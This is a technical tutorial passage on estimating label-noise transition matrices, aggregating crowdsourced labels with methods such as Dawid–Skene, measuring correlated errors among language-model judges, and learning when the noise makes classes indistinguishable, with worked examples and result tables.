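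If the most clearly malignant scan is only 90% likely to be malignant, the copied row is a mix of the two true rows, and the estimated flip rate is 36% instead of 30%. Li, Xia and colleagues remark in *Estimating Noise Transition Matrix with Label Correlations for Noisy Multi-Label Learning* (2022) that the anchor-point assumption is hard to check with only noisy labels.

The bigger practical problem is that the estimate depends on the predicted probabilities for a single example. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama show that networks trained on noisy labels are badly overconfident, with predictions more extreme than the channel could produce. If the network gives the malignant scan a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.7, the estimated flip rate is 2% and the correction has almost no effect.

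### Fitting the matrix and the classifier together

With three classes, each noisy posterior is a weighted average of the three rows of $T$. Plotted as points, the noisy posteriors therefore lie inside a triangle with those rows as its corners. Many triangles enclose the same points, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points*, pick the smallest. They train the network $q$ and an adjustable matrix $\hat T$ together to minimise

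$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \ell\left(\hat T^{\top}q(x_k),\, \tilde y_k\right) + \lambda \log\det\hat T$$

where $\tilde y_k$ is the recorded label of example $k$. The first term is the forward-corrected loss. The determinant is proportional to the area of the triangle (for two classes it is $1-\rho_+-\rho_-$), so the second term favours small triangles, which means noisy channels. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance.

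If there are anchor points, they sit on the corners, and the smallest triangle enclosing all the points is the true one. But Li, Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough for the clean posteriors to be "sufficiently scattered". For three classes this means, roughly, that the region they span must contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of all possible posteriors. The condition holds, for example, if every pair of classes has some examples with an 80–20 split between them and others with a 20–80 split, with the third class ruled out, even if no example's class is certain. If the splits are only two-thirds to one-third, the condition fails, because an upside-down triangle of the same size also encloses every point. With two classes the condition is no weaker than requiring anchor points.

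When the condition fails, the smallest triangle can be smaller than the true one, and the method again overstates the noise. *Fundamental Limits of Learning High-dimensional Simplices in Noisy Regimes* (2025), which concerns fitting such shapes to points in general, warns that minimum-volume estimates can be highly inaccurate if the points contain errors. Estimated posteriors do contain errors, but a single stray point can't determine the triangle because the training loss averages over the whole dataset. *DELTA* (2025) uses the method to train diffusion models, which generate data such as images, on wrongly labelled examples.

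Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama apply the preference to the predictions instead of the matrix. A channel can never move two posteriors further apart. For example, if two scans have clean posteriors of 0.9 and 0.2 and noisy posteriors of 0.64 and 0.22, the gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.42. Their method, total variation regularisation, therefore rewards the network for large average gaps between its predictions for random pairs of examples, as long as the predictions still fit the noisy labels after passing through $\hat T$. The proof requires the data to contain anchor points, but the program doesn't have to find them. If there were no anchor points, the reward would push the most extreme predictions towards 0 and 1, and the method would overstate the noise in the same way as before.

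Zhang, Tian and Li instead assume that the clean posterior follows the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, which levels off at 0 and 1. After the medical channel, the noisy posterior levels off at 0.1 and 0.7, and the error rates can be determined from those two values. They prove that, under this assumption, $T$ is identifiable if the features aren't redundant, and that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. But if the clean posterior itself leveled off at 0.1 and 0.7, because some scans are never clear, this method would wrongly count that ambiguity as label noise.

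### Counting disagreements

If the true classes of some examples are known, $T$ can be estimated by counting. For example, the estimated flip rate for positives is the share of trusted positives that the original process recorded as negative. If that estimate is 30%, its standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 trusted positives and 1.4 with 1,000. With 100 classes, even 100 trusted labels per class means 10,000 labels. This method requires no anchor points and no assumption about shape, but the trusted examples have to be typical. If experts check only the sharp scans, and sharp scans have fewer errors, the estimate will be too low for the other scans.

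Confident learning, the method behind the ImageNet audit by Northcutt and colleagues, uses a network in place of the experts. It presumes that an example belongs to class $j$ if the network's predicted probability of $j$ is at least the average of that probability among examples recorded as $j$. It then compares these presumed classes with the recorded ones.

Suppose that all 1,000 scans are clear-cut and that the network has learned the noisy posterior exactly, so it gives every true positive a 0.7 chance of being recorded as positive and every true negative a 0.1 chance. The average of this prediction over the 400 recorded positives is 0.625, which serves as the threshold for counting a scan as positive, and all the true positives pass it. The threshold for negatives is the average predicted chance of "negative" over the 600 recorded negatives, which is 0.75, and all the true negatives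 pass it with 0.9. The program therefore counts 500 positives, of which 150 are recorded as negative, and this gives the correct error rate of 30%. The predictions could be somewhat off without changing this count, as long as they stay on the same side of the threshold. A scan with a clean posterior of one half passes neither threshold and isn't counted.

However, if the network has memorised the wrong labels, its predictions match them and the error count is zero. The predictions for each example should therefore come from a network that did not train on it. Li, Xia and colleagues also warn that methods that count errors on selected examples tend to select easy ones. This does no harm if the error rate depends only on the class and the selection only on the features. But if blurry scans are mislabelled more often, the estimate will be too low.

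Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, use fractional counts. They first train a network $q$ on examples whose recorded labels look correct, and then compute

$$\hat T_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k q_i(x_k)\,\mathbf 1[\tilde y_k = j]}{\sum_k q_i(x_k)}$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A scan that the network rates 80% likely to be malignant counts as 0.8 of a positive and 0.2 of a negative. This formula works for clear-cut examples but goes wrong on doubtful ones, even if the network's probabilities are exactly right. If half the scans have a clean posterior of 0.8 and half of 0.2, it estimates the medical channel's flip rates as 49% and 29% instead of 30% and 10%, because the program credits each recorded label to both classes.

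### How accurate are the estimates?

Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama compared five estimators on the same photographs with corrupted labels. In the table, 40% of each class's labels were switched to one other class. The error in $T$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between a true row and its estimate, averaged over the rows and multiplied by 100. Assuming no noise would give an error of 40. Accuracy is the percentage correct on clean test labels.

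| Estimator | CIFAR-10: error in T | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: error in T | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 40 | 65.5 | 40 | 44.0 |
| Anchor points | 39.1 | 65.4 | 39.8 | 44.2 |
| Anchor points, revised during training | 39.1 | 65.5 | 39.5 | 44.1 |
| Anchor points, adjusted by counting | 19.4 | 80.9 | 33.3 | 46.2 |
| Total variation, T fitted by gradient steps | 1.6 | 89.8 | 37.8 | 45.7 |
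| Total variation, T from running counts | 8.5 | 88.5 | 29.5 | 56.0 |

The anchor-point estimates hardly differ from assuming no noise, as expected from overconfidence, and correcting with them brings no benefit. On CIFAR-10, total variation regularisation comes within about two points of the 91.9% that the same network reached on clean labels. With 100 classes, every estimator leaves most of the error, and even the best accuracy is far below the 70.6% from clean labels. The version with running counts also estimates noise where there is none. On uncorrupted CIFAR-100, its error in $T$ was 22, though this lowered accuracy by less than a point. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, it raised accuracy from 69.9% to 71.7%, while the anchor-point method added less than 0.1 points.

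None of these methods came with a bound on its error for a finite dataset. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, September 2026) gives one for a new estimator, which replaces the single anchor point with a group of examples. For each class $j$, the program uses half the data to train a classifier that separates examples recorded as $j$ from all others. In the other half, it looks for a group of at least a given size with the highest possible share of examples recorded as $j$. The shares of each recorded label in this group become row $j$ of the estimated transition matrix.

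For a group of $m$ examples, chosen without looking at the labels used for the count, every entry in the row is within

$$\frac{2}{T_{jj}-\max_{l\neq j}T_{lj}}\,(R+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{m}}$$

of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $K$ is the number of classes and $R$ is the smallest share of other classes that any group of the required size could contain. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one, judged by recorded labels. A larger group reduces the second term but usually raises $R$. If even the purest small groups contain other classes, some of the bias is unavoidable.

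For the positives of the medical channel, the fraction is 2/(0.7 − 0.1), or 3.3. With a group of 1,000, 2% of them negatives, and no shortfall, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.067 + 0.086, or about 0.15. The actual bias from 2% impurity is 0.012, so the bound is conservative. One of the two practical versions chooses its group by moving a cutoff on the classifier's scores. Its bound has a constant of 1,000 instead of 2 under the square root, so for a group of 1,000 it exceeds 1 and is useless.

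In theory, a group's label shares have an advantage over anchor points because their sampling error shrinks faster as data accumulates. Anchor points require estimating a probability at a single point, which gets much harder as the number of features grows. With 16 features and a moderately smooth posterior, halving the worst-case error of that estimate takes $2^{18}$ (about 260,000) times as many examples. Halving the sampling error of a group's label shares takes four times as many.

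De Juan and colleagues measured the average absolute error per entry of $T$. The table also includes the error from assuming no noise, for scale. The second practical version varies the penalty for leaving an example out of the group instead of moving a cutoff.

| Data and noise | No noise assumed | Anchor points | New, by cutoff | New, by penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
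| CIFAR-10, 45% to one class | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Letter (26 classes), 20% uniform | 0.015 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Letter (26 classes), 45% to one class | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Satellite (6 classes), 20% uniform | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| Satellite (6 classes), 45% to one class | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

The new estimator is usually more accurate, and on Letter the anchor-point estimate is worse than assuming no noise. The anchor-point estimate was slightly better on Satellite with 45% noise. It also did far better on CIFAR-10 than in the earlier comparison, where an error of 39.1 corresponds to 0.078 per entry. This is probably because de Juan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to features from a pretrained network, which leaves less room for memorising wrong labels than training a deep network from scratch on the noisy labels, as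 Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama did.

These tests compared the new method only with anchor points and an oracle that started from the true $T$. Total variation regularisation's best CIFAR-10 result in the earlier table amounts to an error of 0.003 per entry, so the new method may not be the most accurate available. It also needs a separate classifier for each class (the penalty version trained 520 for the 26 letters), and it may work poorly for rare classes.

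### What a wrong matrix costs

Suppose someone assumes that 20% of labels are flipped in each class, when the true rates are the medical channel's 30% and 10%. The assumed rates leave the threshold at 0.5 instead of the correct 0.4, so the classifier misclassifies every example with a clean posterior between 0.5 and 0.667. It would make exactly the same mistakes without any correction, even though the assumed average error rate is right for balanced classes.

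Each mistake adds fairly little to the error rate, because the labels of these examples are uncertain anyway. At $p = 0.6$, the worse decision is wrong 60% of the time and the better one 40%. If clean posteriors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the misestimate would change the decision on a sixth of all examples but raise the overall error rate only from 25% to 27.8%. The increase would be larger in a dataset with more examples in the affected range.

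The probabilities are affected more widely. Forward correction with the assumed matrix fits $q$ so that $0.2 + 0.6q = 0.1 + 0.6p$, which gives $q = p - 0.167$. For every scan with a clean posterior above 0.167, the predicted probability of malignancy is about 17 percentage points too low, and below that the best available prediction is 0. A hospital that orders a biopsy whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10% would then skip it for every patient whose true risk is between 10% and 26.7%.

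For two-class decisions, only the difference between the two flip rates matters, because the threshold is $(1-\rho_++\rho_-)/2$. Someone who assumes 40% and 20% on the same channel overstates both rates by ten points but still gets the correct threshold of 0.4. The estimated probabilities are again wrong, but this time they are too extreme, and a true 0.7 becomes 0.8. An estimator that overstates the noise equally in both classes can therefore produce a good classifier but bad risk estimates, and measuring only accuracy won't reveal the problem.

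## What do labels from several workers reveal?

If workers err independently, several labels per example can be enough to estimate every worker's error rates, without clean labels or the examples' features. A worker who often contradicts colleagues who agree with each other is probably careless. Dawid and Skene turned this idea into an estimation method in 1979, and most later methods for crowdsourced labels build on it.

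### Three workers and two classes

In the smallest case, three workers, A, B and C, label the same examples. Half the examples are positive, and each worker is equally accurate on both classes. If positive labels are written as +1 and negative ones as −1, a worker's $a$ is the average product of their label and the true one. A worker with accuracy $p$ has $a = 2p-1$, which is 1 for a worker who is always right, 0 for one who guesses at random and −1 for one who is always wrong.

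Without the true labels, nobody can observe $a$ directly. But anyone can compute the average product of two workers' labels, and if their errors are independent it equals $a_A a_B$. It is also the share of examples on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree. With balanced classes, this is the correlation between their answers. Suppose that A and B agree on 74% of examples, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The correlations are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, and

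$$a_A = \sqrt{\frac{(a_A a_B)(a_A a_C)}{a_B a_C}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12}} = 0.8$$

so A is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

The square root also has a negative solution. Workers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would agree exactly as often as workers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether the group is mostly right or mostly wrong. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses a version of this formula for any number of classes and assumes that workers are better than chance on average. If the estimated accuracies average below chance, its program reverses them all. Individual workers may still be worse than chance, but if most of them are hostile, the program's estimates come out reversed. A later section covers colluding majorities.

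The accuracies also show how to combine the answers. A worker who is right 90% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 9, and independent pieces of evidence multiply. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote, in which each worker has the weight

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives A a weight of 2.20, B 1.39 and C 0.41. B and C's combined weight is 1.79, so they can't outvote A, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 87.6% of the time, because it lets B and C overrule A. A worker known to be right only 10% of the time would get a weight of −2.20, which has the same effect as reversing that worker's answers.

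### Dawid and Skene's two steps

In real crowds, the classes are often unbalanced, and a worker may be good at recognising one class and bad at another. Dawid and Skene's model therefore has a confusion matrix $T^{(w)}$ for each worker $w$. The method starts from a guess at the true labels, usually the majority vote. It estimates the matrices by counting how often each worker's labels agree or disagree with this guess for each class, uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats.

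To estimate the true labels, let $\pi_i$ be the share of examples in class $i$ and $\tilde y_{kw}$ the label that worker $w$ gave to example $k$. The probability that example $k$ belongs to class $i$ is

$$q_{ki} = \frac{\pi_i \prod_w T^{(w)}_{i,\,\tilde y_{kw}}}{\sum_l \pi_l \prod_w T^{(w)}_{l,\,\tilde y_{kw}}}$$

where the product covers the workers who labelled that example. Suppose that the classes are balanced and that two workers each have the medical channel as their confusion matrix, so they miss 30% of positives and 10% of negatives. If both call a scan positive, the odds are 0.7 × 0.7 to 0.1 × 0.1, and it is positive with probability 98%. If they disagree, the odds are 0.7 × 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.9, or 70%. The disagreement isn't a tie, because these workers rarely call a negative scan positive.

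To re-estimate the confusion matrices, the program counts each worker's answers, splitting each example between the classes:

$$T^{(w)}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k q_{ki}\,\mathbf 1[\tilde y_{kw}=j]}{\sum_k q_{ki}}$$

The sums cover the examples that worker $w$ labelled. The disputed scan counts as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative. The new $\pi_i$ is the average of $q_{ki}$ over all examples, and the program repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The same kind of fractional count was biased on doubtful examples in the previous section because its probabilities came from the features alone. Here the probabilities depend on the labels that the program is counting, which removes the bias if the model is correct.

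The procedure is an instance of expectation–maximisation (EM). Each round raises the probability that the model assigns to the workers' answers, but the program can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. In an extreme case, the program starts by assuming that every worker clicks at random. The workers' answers then have no effect on $q$, and the program never leaves its starting guess.

The method also needs many labels per worker. With $J$ workers and $K$ classes, it has $(JK+1)(K-1)$ unknowns. Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, studied 148 trained judges who rated 48 search results on a five-point scale. That makes 2,964 unknowns for 6,008 ratings, or about two ratings per unknown. When they reduced the number of ratings per item, Dawid and Skene's method lost more accuracy than the alternatives. Their remedy pulls each judge's matrix towards a common pattern in which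 judges are usually right. On artificial data from three judges, its accuracy stayed above 90% with as few as five items. On the real ratings it was only slightly better than majority vote, perhaps because these judges were well trained and knew that someone was checking their work.

On open crowdsourcing platforms, a few workers typically do most of the labelling and the rest label only a handful of items. Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) simulated 100 workers and 1,000 two-class tasks in *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*. When each worker labelled ten tasks or fewer, Dawid and Skene's method did little better than chance. At ten labels per worker, the average task has only one label, so the method has few agreements between workers to learn from. Sorting the workers into groups that share a confusion matrix kept accuracy high, because each matrix was then estimated from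 more labels. The simulation was well suited to grouping, because its workers came in two types, honest and adversarial.

### Why three labels are enough

With two classes, two labels per example don't pin down the error rates. Liu and colleagues give an example in which both labels come from the same channel:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true positives | 70% | 80% |
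| Positives recorded as negative | 20% | 24.2% |
| Negatives recorded as positive | 20% | 7% |
| Chance that one label is positive | 62% | 62% |
| Chance that two labels are both positive | 46% | 46% |
| Chance that three labels are all positive | 36.1% | 34.8% |

Only the last row distinguishes the explanations. Two labels give only two independent facts, how often a label is positive and how often both are, but there are three unknowns, so the third fact has to come from a third label.

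The general result comes from the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, who studied three-way tables of numbers in the 1970s. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number $r$ such that every set of $r$ rows is linearly independent. For $m$ workers who err independently, the confusion matrices and class shares are identifiable if

$$\sum_{w=1}^{m} \text{Kruskal rank of } T^{(w)} \;\geq\; 2K + m - 1$$

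For three workers, the right side is $2K+2$. An invertible matrix has Kruskal rank $K$, so the ranks of three sum to $3K$, which is enough for any number of classes. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that three independent labels from one full-rank channel are necessary and sufficient to identify it. Two can suffice under extra assumptions, such as balanced classes with equal error rates. The next section covers repeated labels from rank-deficient channels.

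Adding a worker who clicks at random doesn't affect whether Kruskal's condition holds. Such a worker's matrix has identical rows and therefore a Kruskal rank of 1, which raises both sides of the inequality by 1. With two classes, three workers whose answers depend on the true class are enough, however many random clickers are added. With more classes, two workers with full-rank matrices and a third whose matrix has no two proportional rows also satisfy the condition.

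### Borrowing labels from similar examples

Most datasets have only one label per example, but similar examples may provide the other two. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that every example has the same true class as its two nearest neighbours. They find these neighbours by comparing the features that a neural network computes from each image, since raw pixels are a poor guide to similarity. The three recorded labels then act like three labels for one example, as long as their errors are independent and follow the same matrix.

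On the medical channel with balanced classes, 40% of scans have a positive label, both labels are positive in 25% of neighbouring pairs, and all three are positive in 17.2% of triples. Only an even class split with flip rates of 30% and 10% fits these figures, apart from the same solution with the class names swapped. The method requires no anchor points and uses every example instead of a few extreme ones. *Beyond Images* (2022) points out that the method also doesn't require training a network on the noisy labels if suitable features already exist.

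If neighbours belong to different classes, though, the method mistakes their disagreement for label noise. According to Liu and colleagues, more than 99% of examples met the condition in experiments with features from a network trained on clean labels, but only about 80% did with features learned from noisy labels. In their own test on CIFAR-10, they moved 30% of each class's labels to another class and compared three sets of features, all learned from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. With features from a network trained on slightly noisy labels, the average error per entry of $T$ was 0.145, which is worse than the 0.060 from assuming no noise. The two sets of features learned without any labels reduced the error to 0.044 and 0.037, both still more than half the error from assuming no noise.

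### A better starting point, and the best possible vote

EM can stop at a poor solution, so Zhang and colleagues compute a starting point that provably lies near the right solution. They split the workers at random into three groups and average the labels within each group, treating each group as one worker. They tabulate how often each combination of labels occurs across the groups. If errors are independent, this three-way table is a sum with one term per class. Each term is the product of the class's share and the three groups' average rows for that class.

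To recover the terms, the program first uses the tables for pairs of groups to change coordinates so that the terms are perpendicular. It then repeatedly multiplies a vector by the transformed three-way table until the vector converges on one of the terms. The program names each recovered row after its largest entry, which is correct if every group, on average, gives the right label more often than any particular wrong one. To get an individual worker's matrix, it compares that worker's labels with the averages of another group. Such methods are called spectral because they use eigenvectors.

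Zhang and colleagues prove that a single round of EM from this starting point gives nearly optimal estimates, given enough workers and items. The number of items in the theorem grows with the fifth power of the number of classes, so it is 3,125 times as large for ten classes as for two. Their experiments were more encouraging. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels after aggregation:

| Task | Items | Workers | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral estimate |
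|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 39 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Textual entailment | 800 | 164 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 762 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Dog breeds | 807 | 52 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| Web search relevance | 2,665 | 177 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 |

Estimating confusion matrices beat majority voting on all five tasks and halved the errors on the bird task. The starting point made little difference in practice, so the spectral step is useful mostly for its theoretical guarantee.

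How good could any method be? Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, answer this for a large number of independent workers. With two classes and equal error rates for both, the lowest achievable error rate shrinks roughly like

$$\prod_{w=1}^{m} 2\sqrt{p_w(1-p_w)}$$

A worker with 90% accuracy contributes a factor of 0.6, one with 80% accuracy 0.8, and one with 60% accuracy 0.98. It takes 25 workers at 60% to match one at 90%. Workers with 20% and 80% accuracy have the same factor. For a 1% error rate, the formula gives 21 workers at 80%, but 13 are enough because the formula leaves out a factor that shrinks more slowly as workers are added.

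The weighted vote achieves this rate, even with estimated weights if the estimates are accurate enough. Majority voting achieves it only if all workers are equally accurate.

### When workers share their errors

Suppose that C stops working and copies B's answers. A is still 90% accurate and B 80%. B and C now have a correlation of 1, and each has a correlation of 0.48 with A. The formula for three workers gives

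$$a_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.48}{1}} = 0.48, \qquad a_B = a_C = \sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 1}{0.48}} = 1$$

It estimates that B and C are perfect and that A, who is actually the best worker, is 74% accurate. A vote weighted by these estimates always follows B and C and is right 80% of the time, which is worse than A alone.

More data won't expose the mistake, because two perfect workers and one with 74% accuracy would produce the same pattern of answers. A fourth worker, D, makes a check possible. If all errors are independent, the correlation of A and B times that of C and D equals the correlation of A and D times that of B and C. Copying breaks this equality, but the check doesn't show who is at fault, because B and C might be copying, or they might both be perfect while A and D make the same mistakes. A few trusted labels would show which explanation is right.

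Workers who have no contact can still share errors because some examples are hard. Suppose every worker labels the easy half of the examples correctly and has a 60% chance of labeling each hard example correctly, independently of the other workers. Each worker is then 80% accurate, but the errors of any two workers have a correlation of 0.25. As a result, the formula for three workers overestimates each worker's accuracy as 86%. If the chance of a correct label on hard examples were only 40%, adding more workers would make the majority wrong more often on those examples.

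Jeong and Chung (2023), in *Recovering Top-Two Answers and Confusion Probability in Multi-Choice Crowdsourcing*, argue that assigning each worker a fixed accuracy makes reliable workers look unreliable when questions are confusing. In the web search data in the table above, workers could choose among five answers, but the two most common answers to each question made up 80% of the total. Their model therefore gives each question a most tempting wrong answer and a probability of confusing it with the right one. A worker's reliability is how often they choose between these two answers instead of guessing at random.

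### Language models as annotators

Shared errors are a bigger problem when the workers are language models, because models that learned from similar text may well make similar mistakes. Developers often have several models vote on which of two answers is better, then train another model on the result.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Using one model to grade another therefore inflates the scores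 of weaker models, because the grader accepts wrong answers that it would have given too.

The estimate that nine judges can be worth two comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The errors of two models had an average correlation $\rho$ of 0.391. The effective number of votes among $k$ judges is

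$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = 2.18$$

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or 2.6 votes.

The formula compares variances. The average error rate of the nine judges varies by chance as much as that of 2.18 independent judges, which doesn't mean that two judges could replace the panel. The correlated errors still greatly reduced the panel's accuracy. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly more than the 71.8% of the best single model, whereas Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same confusion matrices reached 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

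Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. But ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0.

Aggregation methods more sophisticated than majority vote hardly helped. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on the first dataset, below majority vote, as one would expect if it counts shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Across four datasets, neither this method nor weighting judges by their accuracy on reference answers closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting.

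Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. Their results for 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench show that effective votes and accuracy are different things:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
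| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The same three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The same six plus the five small models, one prompt each | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest judges had the fewest effective votes and the most accurate majority. The ten-judge panel did so badly partly because ties counted as wrong. Adding weak judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective votes but raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three strong judges averaged only 71%, and the mixed panel had the most accurate majority vote, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three strong judges.

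The correlation of 0.56 may be partly due to label noise. When a reference answer is wrong, all the judges who give the right answer appear to err together. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge independently erred on another 4% of pairs, the judges would appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong reference answers by flipping up to 10% of all reference answers, and the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this test on the small models, which make many errors of their own, so wrong reference answers would affect their correlation less.

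Trusted labels make it possible to measure how often judges err together, which agreement among the judges can't establish. In Kohli's data, about 200 items with reference answers were enough for a stable estimate of the effective votes. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples per dataset to choose between majority voting and rules that discount shared errors. Their program selected plain majority voting on each of eight datasets about factual accuracy.

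## What can still be learned when the noise makes classes indistinguishable?

A program can still learn every decision that doesn't depend on the distinction the noise has erased. Suppose that crowd workers sort photographs into cats, lynxes and dogs, and that none of them can tell a cat from a lynx. Their transition matrix $T$ then has two equal rows:

| True class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as lynx | Recorded as dog |
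|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Lynx | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

A group of blurry photographs with a clean posterior of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for cat, lynx and dog has a noisy posterior of (0.29, 0.29, 0.42). A clean posterior of (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) would give the same noisy posterior. The best answer is "cat" in the first case and "lynx" in the second, but no number of labels from these workers can show which case is real, even if $T$ is known exactly.

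Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that if two possibilities produce identical data and no single answer is best for both, the worst-case excess error stays above a fixed positive amount at every sample size. In this example, always answering "cat" is wrong 50% of the time in one case and 90% in the other, and with "lynx" these rates are swapped. Tossing a coin between them is wrong 70% of the time in both cases. The safest answer is "dog", which is wrong 60% of the time in both. That is 10 percentage points more than the best answer in each case, and any other rule has a larger excess in at least one of them.

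### Deficient channels that look harmless

A channel is rank-deficient if some row of $T$ is a linear combination of the others. Two equal rows are easy to spot. The following channel has the same defect, although its rows all differ and the right label is the likeliest one for every class:

| True class | Recorded as cat | Recorded as lynx | Recorded as dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
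| Lynx | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The dog row is the average of the other two, so a group of photographs that are all dogs gets the same mix of labels as a group that is half cats and half lynxes. This happens because these workers answer "dog" 38% of the time whatever the animal is (last column), which means a "dog" label tells us nothing about which animal is in the photograph.

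An estimate of $T$ from real data will almost never be exactly deficient. If the estimated dog row were (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), the matrix would have an inverse, but backward correction would use weights as large as 31, which would cause enormous variance. $T$ always has an inverse, and so is never deficient, if every class gets its right label more than half the time, because the correct entry in each row is then larger than the sum of the others.

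Low accuracy alone doesn't make a channel deficient. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama, 2021) gives an example with three classes, where errors are split evenly between the two wrong ones. At an error rate of two thirds, every row of the noise matrix is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the labels carry no information about the true class. At an error rate of 100%, the matrix is invertible again because each label reliably rules out one class.

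Labels that name a class the example does not belong to are called complementary labels. Workers may find them easier to give when there are many classes to choose from. If there are $K$ classes and the worker picks a wrong one uniformly at random, the clean posterior is

$$p_i(x) = 1 - (K-1)\,\tilde p_i(x)$$

With three classes, a photograph that gets the label "not a dog" 10% of the time is therefore a dog with probability 0.8.

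With many classes, complementary labels are informative in theory but nearly useless in practice. Under van Rooyen and Williamson's bounds, matching one clean label when there are 100 classes takes between 99 and 9,801 complementary labels. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods typically reach only 5% to 7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, even with simulated complementary labels that contain no mistakes.

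Their solution is to deliberately make the noise differ between classes. In the idealised version, each class has its own list of four wrong labels, so a given label is compatible with about four classes on average, instead of 99. Since nobody knows the true classes, the practical version uses a pretrained network to sort the images into clusters and draws four candidate labels at random for each cluster. A vision-language model then picks the candidate that doesn't fit the image. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 6% to 46%. Some of the gain may come from the pretrained network, because the candidate labels carry some of the information in its clusters.

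An uneven channel helps only if the training program accounts for it. Lin and Lin (2022), in *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, tested three methods that ignore the matrix or assume it is uniform. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the methods' accuracy fell from 90–94% with uniform complementary labels to 27–34% with strongly uneven ones. Forward correction with the true matrix reached 95%.

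### Which decisions survive

To see what a deficient channel leaves intact, we can list each answer's loss for every true class. If the classes are cat, lynx and dog, the answer "feline" has 0-1 losses (0, 0, 1) and the answer "dog" has (1, 1, 0), so the difference is $d = (-1, -1, 1)$. For an example with clean posterior $p(x)$, the expected difference in loss is $d \cdot p(x)$, and "feline" is the better answer when this is negative.

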